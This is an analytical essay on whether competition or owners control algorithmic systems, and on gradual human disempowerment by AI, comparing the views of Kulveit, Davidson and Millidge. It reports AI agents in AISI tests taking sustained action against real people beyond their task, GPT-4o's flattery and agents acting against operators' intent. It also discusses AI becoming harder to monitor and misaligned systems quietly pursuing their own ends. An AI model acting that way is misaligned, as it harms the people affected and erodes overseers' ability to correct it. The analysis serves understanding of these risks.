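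The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 account. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its drafters evidently expect that developers will sometimes fail to control their models.

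## Whether competition leaves owners a choice

Laws that make a firm answer for its system assume that the firm could have run it differently. Some critics of technology companies doubt this. They think an owner may understand a harmful system perfectly, have an engineer ready to fix it, and still be unable to act because a rival would take its customers. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

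1. An owner that drops a profitable objective loses users or capital.
2. Rivals or investors then replace that owner.
3. Therefore no owner controls the objective, and competition does.

If this is right, leaked documents about executives who rejected fixes matter less than they seem to. Anyone in Zuckerberg's job, for example, would have had to refuse the wider ranking change that he refused in 2020.

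### Two platforms and a calmer feed

Suppose two social networks, A and B, compete for the same users. Each can run a calm feed or an angry one. The table gives their yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's first:

| | B runs a calm feed | B runs an angry feed |
|---|---|---|
| A runs a calm feed | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| A runs an angry feed | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

Suppose two platforms, A and B, each earn 10 if both keep their feeds calm. If only one runs an angry feed, it takes users from its rival and earns 12, while the rival earns 5. If both run angry feeds, neither gains on the other, both lose some users and advertisers who are tired of the anger, and each earns 8. Each platform earns more with an angry feed whatever the other does, so both end up with 8, though both would prefer 10. The first to calm its feed would drop to 5.

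But a firm that earns $5 billion a year is still in business, so A can afford to calm its feed unless it needs more than that to survive, for instance to repay its debts.

The trap is also weaker if the game lasts for years. Suppose both feeds are calm, and each firm would switch to an angry feed if the other did. The firm that switches first gains $2 billion in the first year, then loses $2 billion in every later year. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs kept prices high in much the same way. However, a platform can't easily see its rival's ranking weights the way a petrol station can see its rival's prices.

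After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, Spanish political parties told the company about a similar trap. They felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning", according to an internal note that Metz quotes. Facebook could have freed them by changing what its ranking rewarded. No company can free the platforms from their own trap, but a law that bound both of them could.

The profits in the table are invented, and a real owner may lose less by making its feed calmer before its rival does. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its users stayed as active as before. If a calmer feed doesn't reduce profits, an owner doesn't need to wait for its rival to adopt one.

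### Corporations as slow AI

The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave a popular version of the argument in a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), in which he called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He argued that every company needs revenue, whatever it makes, and that without revenue it goes bust or a bigger company buys it. In his account, employees are as replaceable as the cells in a body, and even a chief executive who damages the firm has to go.

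Stross's example of such an executive was the film producer Harvey Weinstein. The example fits poorly, because Weinstein's company dismissed him over allegations of sexual abuse, not for putting something else ahead of profit. Stross also accepted that corporations serve "whoever is currently in the driver's seat", so his comparison allows for owners having some control over what a company does.

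Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, made a similar comparison that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. To Chiang, this sounded like a technology startup, which also puts growth above everything else without anyone asking whether that is a good idea. He wrote that the people in charge could ask, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. Boing Boing (2017) went further, describing technology billionaires as only "nominally" in command of their businesses.

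Chiang's essay doesn't fully support the competition argument, though. He wrote that Facebook didn't sell a version without advertisements because it didn't want to. He was also especially worried that Google, Facebook and Amazon had so little competition, and it is harder for the owners of such firms to blame competition for their choices.

### Who controls a company that nobody owns outright

Economists were already debating in the 1930s whether owners control their companies. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, distinguished between having an interest in a business, having power over it, and managing it. A child who inherits a business owns it, but a guardian may control it and hire someone else to run it. Means thought that whoever could choose most of the board usually controlled a large company.

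In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle argued that shareholders were losing control of the largest American companies because they had become too numerous and scattered to act together. They classed 88 of the 200 largest companies as controlled by management, but had direct evidence for only 21 of these, according to Cheffins in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*. A later government study found that 61 of the top 200 had no controlling owner in 1939. The separation of ownership from control became normal only after the Second World War.

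The power that shareholders lost went to executives, so this history doesn't show that nobody is in charge. Scattered shareholders can't easily dismiss an executive who gives up some profit. Investment funds now hold most shares in public companies and could in theory pressure executives, but Cheffins finds that they usually stay passive, especially funds that track a market index and compete on low fees.

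Executives have another reason to care what investors think (Salon, 2026). A share is a claim on future earnings, so its price drops sharply when a company stops growing. Suppose a company will earn $1 billion next year and investors want a 10% return. If they expect its earnings to grow by 5% a year forever, the company is worth $20 billion. If they expect no growth, it is worth $10 billion. An executive with $100 million in shares would lose $50 million, even though the company still earned $1 billion. A growing company can also pay for acquisitions with its own shares, while one that has stopped growing has to find cash.

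### Platforms that copied TikTok

The spread of short videos is good evidence that owners who ignore a rival lose users. TikTok entered the United States in 2018, and Meta soon saw it as a threat. Meta added its own short videos, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. At first Reels earned less per minute than the ordinary feed, but Meta promoted them anyway.

Much of this history comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a November 2025 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had a monopoly in personal social networking. PPC Land reported his finding that Reels, TikTok and YouTube's Shorts had become "virtually—and deliberately—indistinguishable". TikTok had copied Meta too, by investing in features that connect friends, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn't "Like"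 FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*.

Meta had a legal reason to exaggerate its rivals' strength. But the court also relied on experiments and on what people did when an app became unavailable, such as when India banned TikTok. Users moved to the other apps in large numbers, according to Kellogg Hansen, the law firm that represented Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reported that Meta's share of the market was below 50% by time spent. The FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

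In 2018 Facebook promised a feed built around friends and family. Meta told the appeals court that by August 2026 friends supplied less than 15% of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5% of those in Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). Competition had helped push Meta away from a goal its founder had publicly announced.

However, this shows only that Meta needed to offer short videos. Meta still decided which videos to recommend, and TikTok didn't force it to accept a looser safety limit for teenagers than for everyone else.

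Facebook has also accepted lower engagement without obvious damage. In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per user. The company's revenue still grew by 37% that year. The friends-and-family ranking it introduced that month increased revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds, according to an internal note described by Metz. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that this ranking no longer increased visits and that promoting public posts would work better.

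Facebook could therefore withstand a temporary loss of viewing time, but its staff lost interest in the friendlier objective once it stopped producing growth. This is equally consistent with competitive pressure and with an owner who simply wanted more growth.

### Owners whom nobody can easily replace

The claim that investors or rivals replace owners who give up profit is much weaker for the companies at the centre of this dispute. Google found in a study that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. A firm in that position could presumably also afford some unprofitable improvements.

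Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes. In February 2022 Meta's shares fell by 26% in a day after the company reported a small drop in Facebook's daily users and warned about competition from TikTok. By the end of the year they had lost nearly two thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. He laid off 11,000 people that November, so the pressure had some effect. But he stayed in charge, and the virtual reality division lost another $16 billion in 2023, nearly 19 times the $860 million that hiding like counts might have cost in 2020. He could clearly accept large losses for a project he believed in.

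Musk had even more freedom at Twitter, which he bought for $44 billion in October 2022. He dismissed most of the staff and loosened the rules on what people could post. In July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. In March 2025 his company xAI bought the platform in a deal that valued it at $33 billion after debt. Musk remained in control throughout. Few owners could afford such losses, and he didn't use his freedom to make the feed calmer, but it is hard to argue that competition dictated his choices.

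Anthropic's founders went further in protecting themselves from investors. The company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public created a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. The seven co-founders own this share through a company. If most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

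A second special share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. By Means's test, the trustees would therefore control the company. Their share carries no right to profits, so they may be more willing than ordinary shareholders to give up revenue, though nobody knows yet whether they would.

Non-voting shares are an old device. In 1925 the bank Dillon Read controlled the $130 million carmaker Dodge Brothers by investing less than $2.25 million, because most of the other shares had no vote. Means reported that the New York Stock Exchange had since refused to list new non-voting shares. Investors now seem to mind much less. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

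Companies whose owners can't be voted out don't seem to have suffered for it. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Strong companies can probably demand better terms for their founders, so the share structure may not have caused the difference. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that investors abandon such companies.

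Anthropic's founders are safe from a shareholder revolt, but they could still come under pressure from the companies that supply its money and computers. Means noted that a bank can dictate policy to a company deeply in debt to it without choosing any of its directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November 2026. Broadcom, which supplies its computing equipment and offers to lend it money, bought about $1 billion of the stock. Google bought about $10 billion, which reduced by the same amount the further financing Anthropic could request from it.

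### The indebted landlord

An owner under severe pressure can still have a lot of power over other people. Suppose a landlord has five flats and will lose the building if she doesn't pay the bank £5,000 a month. She can't afford to charge very low rents, but she can decide whose rent goes up, whose boiler she repairs first and whom she evicts, so her tenants have to keep her happy. In Bales's terms, she may dominate them if she can ignore their interests, even if she has little freedom in her own finances.

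Similarly, cheaper rivals may limit what Uber can pay drivers. But no rival required Uber to hide passengers' fares from drivers, or to let reviewers in Kraków approve closing a driver's account without speaking to the driver. Competition might therefore excuse Uber's pay rates but not how it treats drivers.

Competition also limits owners' choices less than the argument from competition implies. Suppose a platform needs $6 billion a year to survive and could choose among three feeds that would earn $6.5 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion. Competition rules out none of them, because all three would keep the platform in business. An owner who picks the most profitable feed may claim to have had no alternative, but could have picked either of the other two.

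Sometimes only one of the available feeds would keep the firm in business. An owner who learns that this feed has a harmful effect still can't change that effect without putting the firm at risk. This would be a real loss of control, even if the owner fully understood how the software worked.

### People's pressure and AI's pressure

Such a case wouldn't mean that AI had gained power. The pressure on Meta came from people who opened TikTok instead and from investors who sold Meta's shares. Users as a group had some influence, since Meta gave them more of the videos they were watching elsewhere. Similarly, a wheat farmer in 1900 had no control over the price of wheat, because it depended on what other people bought and sold, not on his plough.

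Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, accepts that companies and future AI systems may both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value. Everyone at Facebook knows that offline friendships matter, for example, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. The reply objects to Chiang's conclusion that fears of AI are therefore misplaced, since the resemblance doesn't show that only companies are dangerous. Calling corporations "slow AIs" makes it easy to miss that a company's power over its customers is not yet an AI's power.

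This could change if AI systems decided how companies compete. Employees sometimes resist from within. Ben Gomes objected when Google's advertising side wanted more searches, and Facebook's staff kept proposing a lower weight for anger until they got it. If software agents did their work, the agents might not object unless developers had trained them to.

Speed could also limit owners' choices. Stross argued that laws already struggle to restrain corporations and would do worse against software that changes faster. According to NAB Amplify, Chiang has compared the economy to a treadmill that people can leave only if they all agree to. Two chief executives, or a legislature, can spend a year negotiating such an agreement. If the companies' agents adjusted the feeds every minute, one company could lose many users before the talks ended.

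AI systems might also replace the customers. Suppose most people let a software assistant choose where they shop, and a store loses half its sales because the assistants prefer a rival. If people told their assistants to find the lowest price, those people are still putting pressure on the store. But if the assistants learned their preferences in training, and neither users nor developers can readily change those preferences, the assistants have some of the power customers used to have. This would meet Lazar's test for a system that exercises power itself.

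AI systems could escape the two-firm trap. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested learned to avoid price wars without instructions to cooperate, so two models running rival feeds might keep both feeds calm. Each platform would earn $10 billion instead of $8 billion, and users would probably be better off too, though no person had made the agreement. Either owner could still overrule its model and go back to an angry feed. But if firms that leave decisions to people can't keep up with those that don't, an owner who often overruled the model would put the business at risk.

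## Which view better predicts what comes next

For the next year or two, the owner-power and lost-control views predict much the same thing, because both expect the firms that own AI systems to make money from them. They differ over what happens as the systems become more capable and take over more of a firm's decisions:

| Question | Owner-power view | Lost-control view |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains income? | Owners, at workers' expense | Owners at first, but AI systems direct more and more of the spending |
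| Who gains influence? | A small number of executives, investors and officials | Eventually no human |
| How often do systems surprise their owners? | Less often, as engineers get better tools | More often, as systems do longer and more varied work |
| How long do surprises last? | Days or weeks, unless the effect is profitable | Months or years, because nobody can find the cause |
| Can owners still switch systems off? | Yes, at a bearable cost | In principle, but the cost rises until it would ruin them |

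### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

The fullest argument for the lost-control predictions comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who think humans could lose control even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys an order. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, though not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed. A government that starves its workers soon has little to tax.
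3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of this hold over the systems.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than human staff do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. For example, firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.
6. Humans may therefore end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and might not survive.

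The argument depends most on the second claim. Even very bad governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their people, partly because they needed those people to farm, fight and pay taxes. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and its police from a robot factory would no longer have that reason. Social feeds give the fourth claim some support, since testing for engagement may have favoured anger without anyone ordering it. But that happened with human staff in charge, so it doesn't show that AI would make things worse.

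In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds a seventh claim that he thinks the argument needs. He expects owners to let their AI systems act alone because this is more efficient, and he expects owners who insist on approving every step to lose to those who don't. He reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming instead that humans will control AI systems because humans will own them.

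Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people direct $95 trillion of a $100 trillion world economy. If the economy grows to $1,000 trillion and people direct $200 trillion of it, they are relatively disempowered, because their share has fallen from 95% to 20% even though they are about twice as rich. If they direct only $20 trillion, and AI-run firms have bid up the price of land and energy, many people may be unable to feed themselves. This is absolute disempowerment, which is close to what Bales calls incapacitation.

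### Davidson's reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has also studied how a small group might use AI to seize power, agrees that most people could lose their influence in this way. But he doesn't see how everyone could lose it as long as AI systems do what their owners want.

His first reason is that even if AI takes all the jobs and human wages disappear, the income goes to the AI's owners, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, they might have nothing left to save. If a copy of an AI worker earns $1 an hour and costs 60 cents to run, firms will add copies until the wage falls to about 60 cents. Governments could also tax whatever the copies did save.

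One critic answered that, by the same reasoning, monkeys had no need to worry about humans, since humans would multiply until they had nothing to spare. Davidson replied that the human economy makes almost nothing for monkeys, but an AI economy would still make things for people. His reply is fair if people still have the money to buy those things.

Davidson also thinks the people at the top could coordinate. He expects a few dozen people to control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Honest AI advisers would warn these leaders that they were about to lose power. The leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. A gradual problem would also give them time to respond.

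He therefore guesses that everyone losing power while AI is aligned to its developers is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If the chance of extreme concentration were 20%, for example, the chance of everyone losing power this way would be 2%. He had spent only a couple of days on the question, so the number shouldn't carry much weight, though his reasons for it are stronger.

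Others expect power to concentrate too. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned AI systems or the humans who control AI seize power. Large fortunes may also grow faster than small ones. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributed partly to better money managers. A fund earning 8% a year grows tenfold in 30 years, while one earning 5% grows a little over fourfold.

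### Why owning capital may not protect owners

The British aristocracy owned most of the country's capital at the start of the Industrial Revolution and dominated its politics, but lost its leading position over the next 100 to 200 years. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects something similar to happen to humans who own the economy when AI takes over its work. He gives five reasons:

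- **New kinds of capital.** Factories and railways became more valuable than farmland, and AI may likewise create assets that today's owners don't hold.
- **No way to own a bit of everything.** Index funds miss most new companies, where much of the growth happens.
- **Leakage.** A landlord who understands farming knows how much rent a farmer can pay, but not what a factory could earn on the same field, so the factory's owner keeps part of the gain.
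- **Dilution.** Even small leaks add up in a fast-growing economy.
- **Weak control.** Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would also think and act faster.

In the dilution argument, the original owners lose part of their share each time the economy renews its capital. If they lose 1% of what remains each round, they still have about half after 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, they have less than half after seven. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so the dilution happens sooner.

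But the aristocrats lost their position to industrialists, who were also human. Millidge's first four reasons explain well why today's rich might not stay rich, which is compatible with Davidson's prediction. They imply a loss for humans in general only if AI systems can keep what the rich lose. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents, though he thinks firms might gradually give their agents more autonomy.

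Weak control is a better answer to Davidson because it doesn't require AI to own anything. In the last century, control of American companies passed from scattered shareholders to executives. If AI systems did the executives' work, shareholders could keep their dividends while no human ran the company.

Kulveit and his co-authors made a similar point in reply to Davidson. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, but the present king has almost no say in raising or spending it, while medieval kings had a lot. A critic objected that kings didn't lose this power peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and other opponents drove out James II, so the comparison may fit a violent AI takeover better than a gradual loss of human control. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't show that formal owners always keep real power.

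Another reply was that consumer protection laws kept most Americans and Canadians from investing in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but buyers get some of the income and almost no say in how the company is run.

Kulveit and his co-authors also asked whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, which Davidson's view allows for. If they served the state as an institution, officials might come to just approve whatever the systems proposed. Davidson asked why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. Neither side has described in much detail how such a struggle would go.

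### The version that Davidson finds most convincing

Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling AI products. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are misaligned with their users and partly pursue their own ends. Anyone who wants to compete must still use them, even if the systems give users only a little value and put over 99% of their effort into something else.

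In this story, people adopt beliefs that justify what they already do. Some decide that AI deserves the resources, and others stop caring about the distant future. The people who see the problem start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to cooperate to stop this. One country's AI also can't confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting how it was trained, which the other country won't allow.

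Davidson also tried a version in which developers know how to align AI with its users but don't. In it, honest systems produce unwelcome statements about their makers, so companies sell flattering ones and come to believe their own marketing. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is a small example of how this could start, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. Davidson also thinks employees would have strong reasons to want honest systems for their own use.

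He found both versions more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. The version with misaligned systems is also a problem for his main argument, which compares gradual disempowerment with other risks on the assumption that AI does what its developers want. That assumption isn't yet safe, since in 2026 several organisations' agents did things their operators hadn't intended.

### Conflict, resistance and older concentrations of power

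Both sides describe a public that does surprisingly little. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In his view, large technological changes have repeatedly led to organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. He also expects the outcome to differ between the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ.

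Jedlička's central idea is that people may react before the technology arrives. If enough of them expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom, they could force governments to restrict it, and their expectation would then help prevent that outcome. He calls such a break the "social singularity".

This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, including Davidson's, since people could also resist a few powerful owners. It is a weaker reason for confidence, because the machine-breakers slowed the machines only briefly, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen whoever is in charge. Strikes also depend on employers needing workers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change.

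Another objection is that most people had little power to begin with. A majority of citizens can't reliably make a company shut down a data centre, and companies broke laws and influenced governments long before they used AI. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* adds that if Kulveit and colleagues overrate how well present systems serve people, they may also overrate people's ability to notice and correct problems. This objection implies that people start from a worse position, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a factory worker with no influence over the government is still better off if the factory can't run without her.

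### How the cases score

Past cases show how the four control questions have turned out so far, though they can't settle a dispute about systems that don't exist yet. The newest cases involve agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents internet access for a test of hacking skills. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which wasn't part of their task. AISI reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest tests of this kind. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI could resume most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

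The table puts this beside the main earlier cases, in order of date:

| Date | Case | Chose the objective? | Could foresee the effect? | Learned of it? | Could change it at a bearable cost? | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | German petrol pricing | Yes | Hardly | Unknown | Probably | Unclear |
| January 2018 | Facebook's new ranking | Yes | In part | Not yet | Not yet clear | Lost control, somewhat |
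| 2018–22 | Uber's account closures | Yes | Yes | Could easily have | Yes | Owner power |
| April 2020 | Facebook's ranking, two years on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or probably | Owner power |
| 2020 | Twitter's political slant | Yes | Perhaps | By 2021 | Only crudely | Lost control, in part |
| 2020–21 | Instagram's like counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Owner power |
| 2021 | Facebook's untraced data | Yes | In general | By 2021 | Only over years | Mixed |
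| 2021 | Zillow's losses | Yes | Largely | Within months | Yes | Owner power |
| 2021–22 | Facebook's ranking fault | Yes | No | Quickly, but not the cause | Only crudely | Lost control for five months |
| 2023 | Uber's dynamic pricing | Yes | Probably | Could easily have | Yes | Owner power |
| 2025 | GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | In general | Within days | Yes | Owner power, after a brief lapse |
| 2025 | Grok's answers | Yes | In part | Within hours or days | Not the overall pattern | Lost control, in part |
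| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Yes | Disputed in court | Within weeks | Not yet clear | Lost control at the time |
| 2026 | AISI's agents | Yes | In general | Afterwards | Yes, by pausing tests | Mixed |

Six cases fit the owner-power view better, five give the lost-control view at least some support, and three are mixed or unclear. These totals matter less than the kinds of cases in each group. Most of the owner-power cases involve a setting that somebody could change, such as a cut-off or a ranking weight, while most of the lost-control cases involve an effect whose cause nobody could find or a system with too many ways to go wrong.

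AISI's pause is good evidence that an off switch can still work. But AISI had no paying customers waiting for its agents, and a company whose agents ran its warehouses would find a two-month pause much harder.

### Whether surprises are becoming more common

The cases fit the pattern the lost-control view predicts. None from before 2021 clearly surprised and hurt the owner, but at least two from 2021 did, as did all four from 2025 and 2026, which involve language models or agents.

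A biased sample could produce the same pattern, because no one writes a report about a dispatch system that spent ten years doing what its owner expected. AI companies have also begun to publish accounts of their agents' misbehaviour, whereas Facebook's problems came out mainly through leaks. Both cases from 2026 happened during tests, where people deliberately give agents dangerous abilities and tasks.

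The number of agents has grown too. If a company runs 1,000 agents and 1% of them misbehave in a month, it has 10 incidents. If it later runs 100,000 agents and only 0.1% misbehave, it has 100 incidents, even though each agent is a tenth as likely to misbehave. Nobody has published industry-wide rates that would separate these explanations.

More incidents could still mean less control, because staff have to investigate each one. A team that can investigate 20 a month would have kept up in the first situation but not the second.

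### Two indicators from 2026

American workers' combined income fell below half of GDP in 2026 for the first time since 1929 (Common Dreams, *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP*, 2026). A separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947, compared with 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). More of the gains are going to corporations and investors, according to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*.

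The figures don't isolate the effect of AI, so they are weaker support for the owner-power view than they appear. Labour's share was falling long before companies had chatbots or agents, and economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms. The figures do show income moving from workers to owners, but Kulveit and colleagues would also expect that for now, and neither view predicts when it would stop.

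The other indicator is how well people can oversee AI systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. If this continues, owners will learn of unwanted effects later or not at all, and so lose the feedback that has been their main way of controlling systems they can't explain. This decline is therefore better evidence for the lost-control view than the income figures are for either view. But it is only evidence of a risk that owners will lose control, since a system that is hard to monitor may still be doing what its owner wants.

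### Observations that would separate the views

Companies could test whether they can still do without their AI agents by turning them off. Suppose a delivery firm does this for one day every year and measures the loss. If it loses 2% of a normal day's revenue in 2027 and 3% in 2032, the owner can still do without the agents. If the loss rises to 90% and the staff can no longer say what the agents do, the owner has little practical ability to turn them off. Banks already do something similar when they practise switching to backup systems.

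Repair times would also help test the two views, if auditors picked the problems at random instead of waiting for companies to report them. The owner-power view predicts that firms will quickly fix effects that hurt them and will delay mainly when an effect is profitable. If firms take longer every year to fix faults that cost them money, greed explains the delay poorly.

Cases where an owner overrules its AI would be useful evidence. For example, a board might order a change that the firm's AI advisers oppose, and then either get the result it wanted or find that it can't. Counting how often boards follow AI advice would show much less, because a board that takes good advice 95% of the time may still be in full control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, notes that deferring to an AI doesn't always disempower people, and that this depends partly on whether they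 end up with a distorted picture of reality.

Finally, someone could trace where the profits of AI-run companies go. The results would support Davidson's prediction if the companies pay out their profits and shareholders spend them as they like, and Millidge's if a growing share goes into projects that no person chose and no owner can stop.

### Owners gain first and lose control later

Both views could be right at different times. 80,000 Hours describes such a sequence in its profile of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. A financial firm adopts AI traders that beat its human rivals, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters succeed, so their competitors copy them. Later, a board tries to change direction against its AI's advice and the share price collapses. Officials find they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

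A delivery company could go through this while its profits rise every year. At first its agents plan a tenth of the routes and 500 human dispatchers plan the rest, so switching the agents off would mean a week of overtime for the dispatchers. Six years later the agents plan every route and bargain with suppliers' agents, profits have tripled, and ten dispatchers remain. Switching the agents off would now stop deliveries for months, so the owner's answer to the fourth control question has changed from yes to no.

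If this forecast is right, rising profits over the next few years would be weak evidence against the lost-control view, because owners would do well until quite late. That also makes the forecast hard to disprove early, so anyone who holds it should say which measurement would change their mind. A good choice would be the cost of switching agents off, which would count against the forecast if it stayed low while agents took over most of the work.

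The owner could also avoid this outcome by paying 100 dispatchers to keep their skills up, if it could afford the wages and rivals didn't undercut it. As long as the owner has that option, saving the money instead is a choice.

Davidson's side has a stronger reply. If the agents reliably do what the owner wants, the owner can change course by telling them to work differently, without needing dispatchers or an off switch. The second half of the forecast therefore depends mainly on whether agents stay somewhat misaligned with their owners, behaving well enough to be worth using but not well enough for the owners to correct them. Davidson doubts that this would last, since people could put millions of AI systems to work researching a fix. But those systems would have the same flaw, and their owners would have to judge whether the fix had worked.
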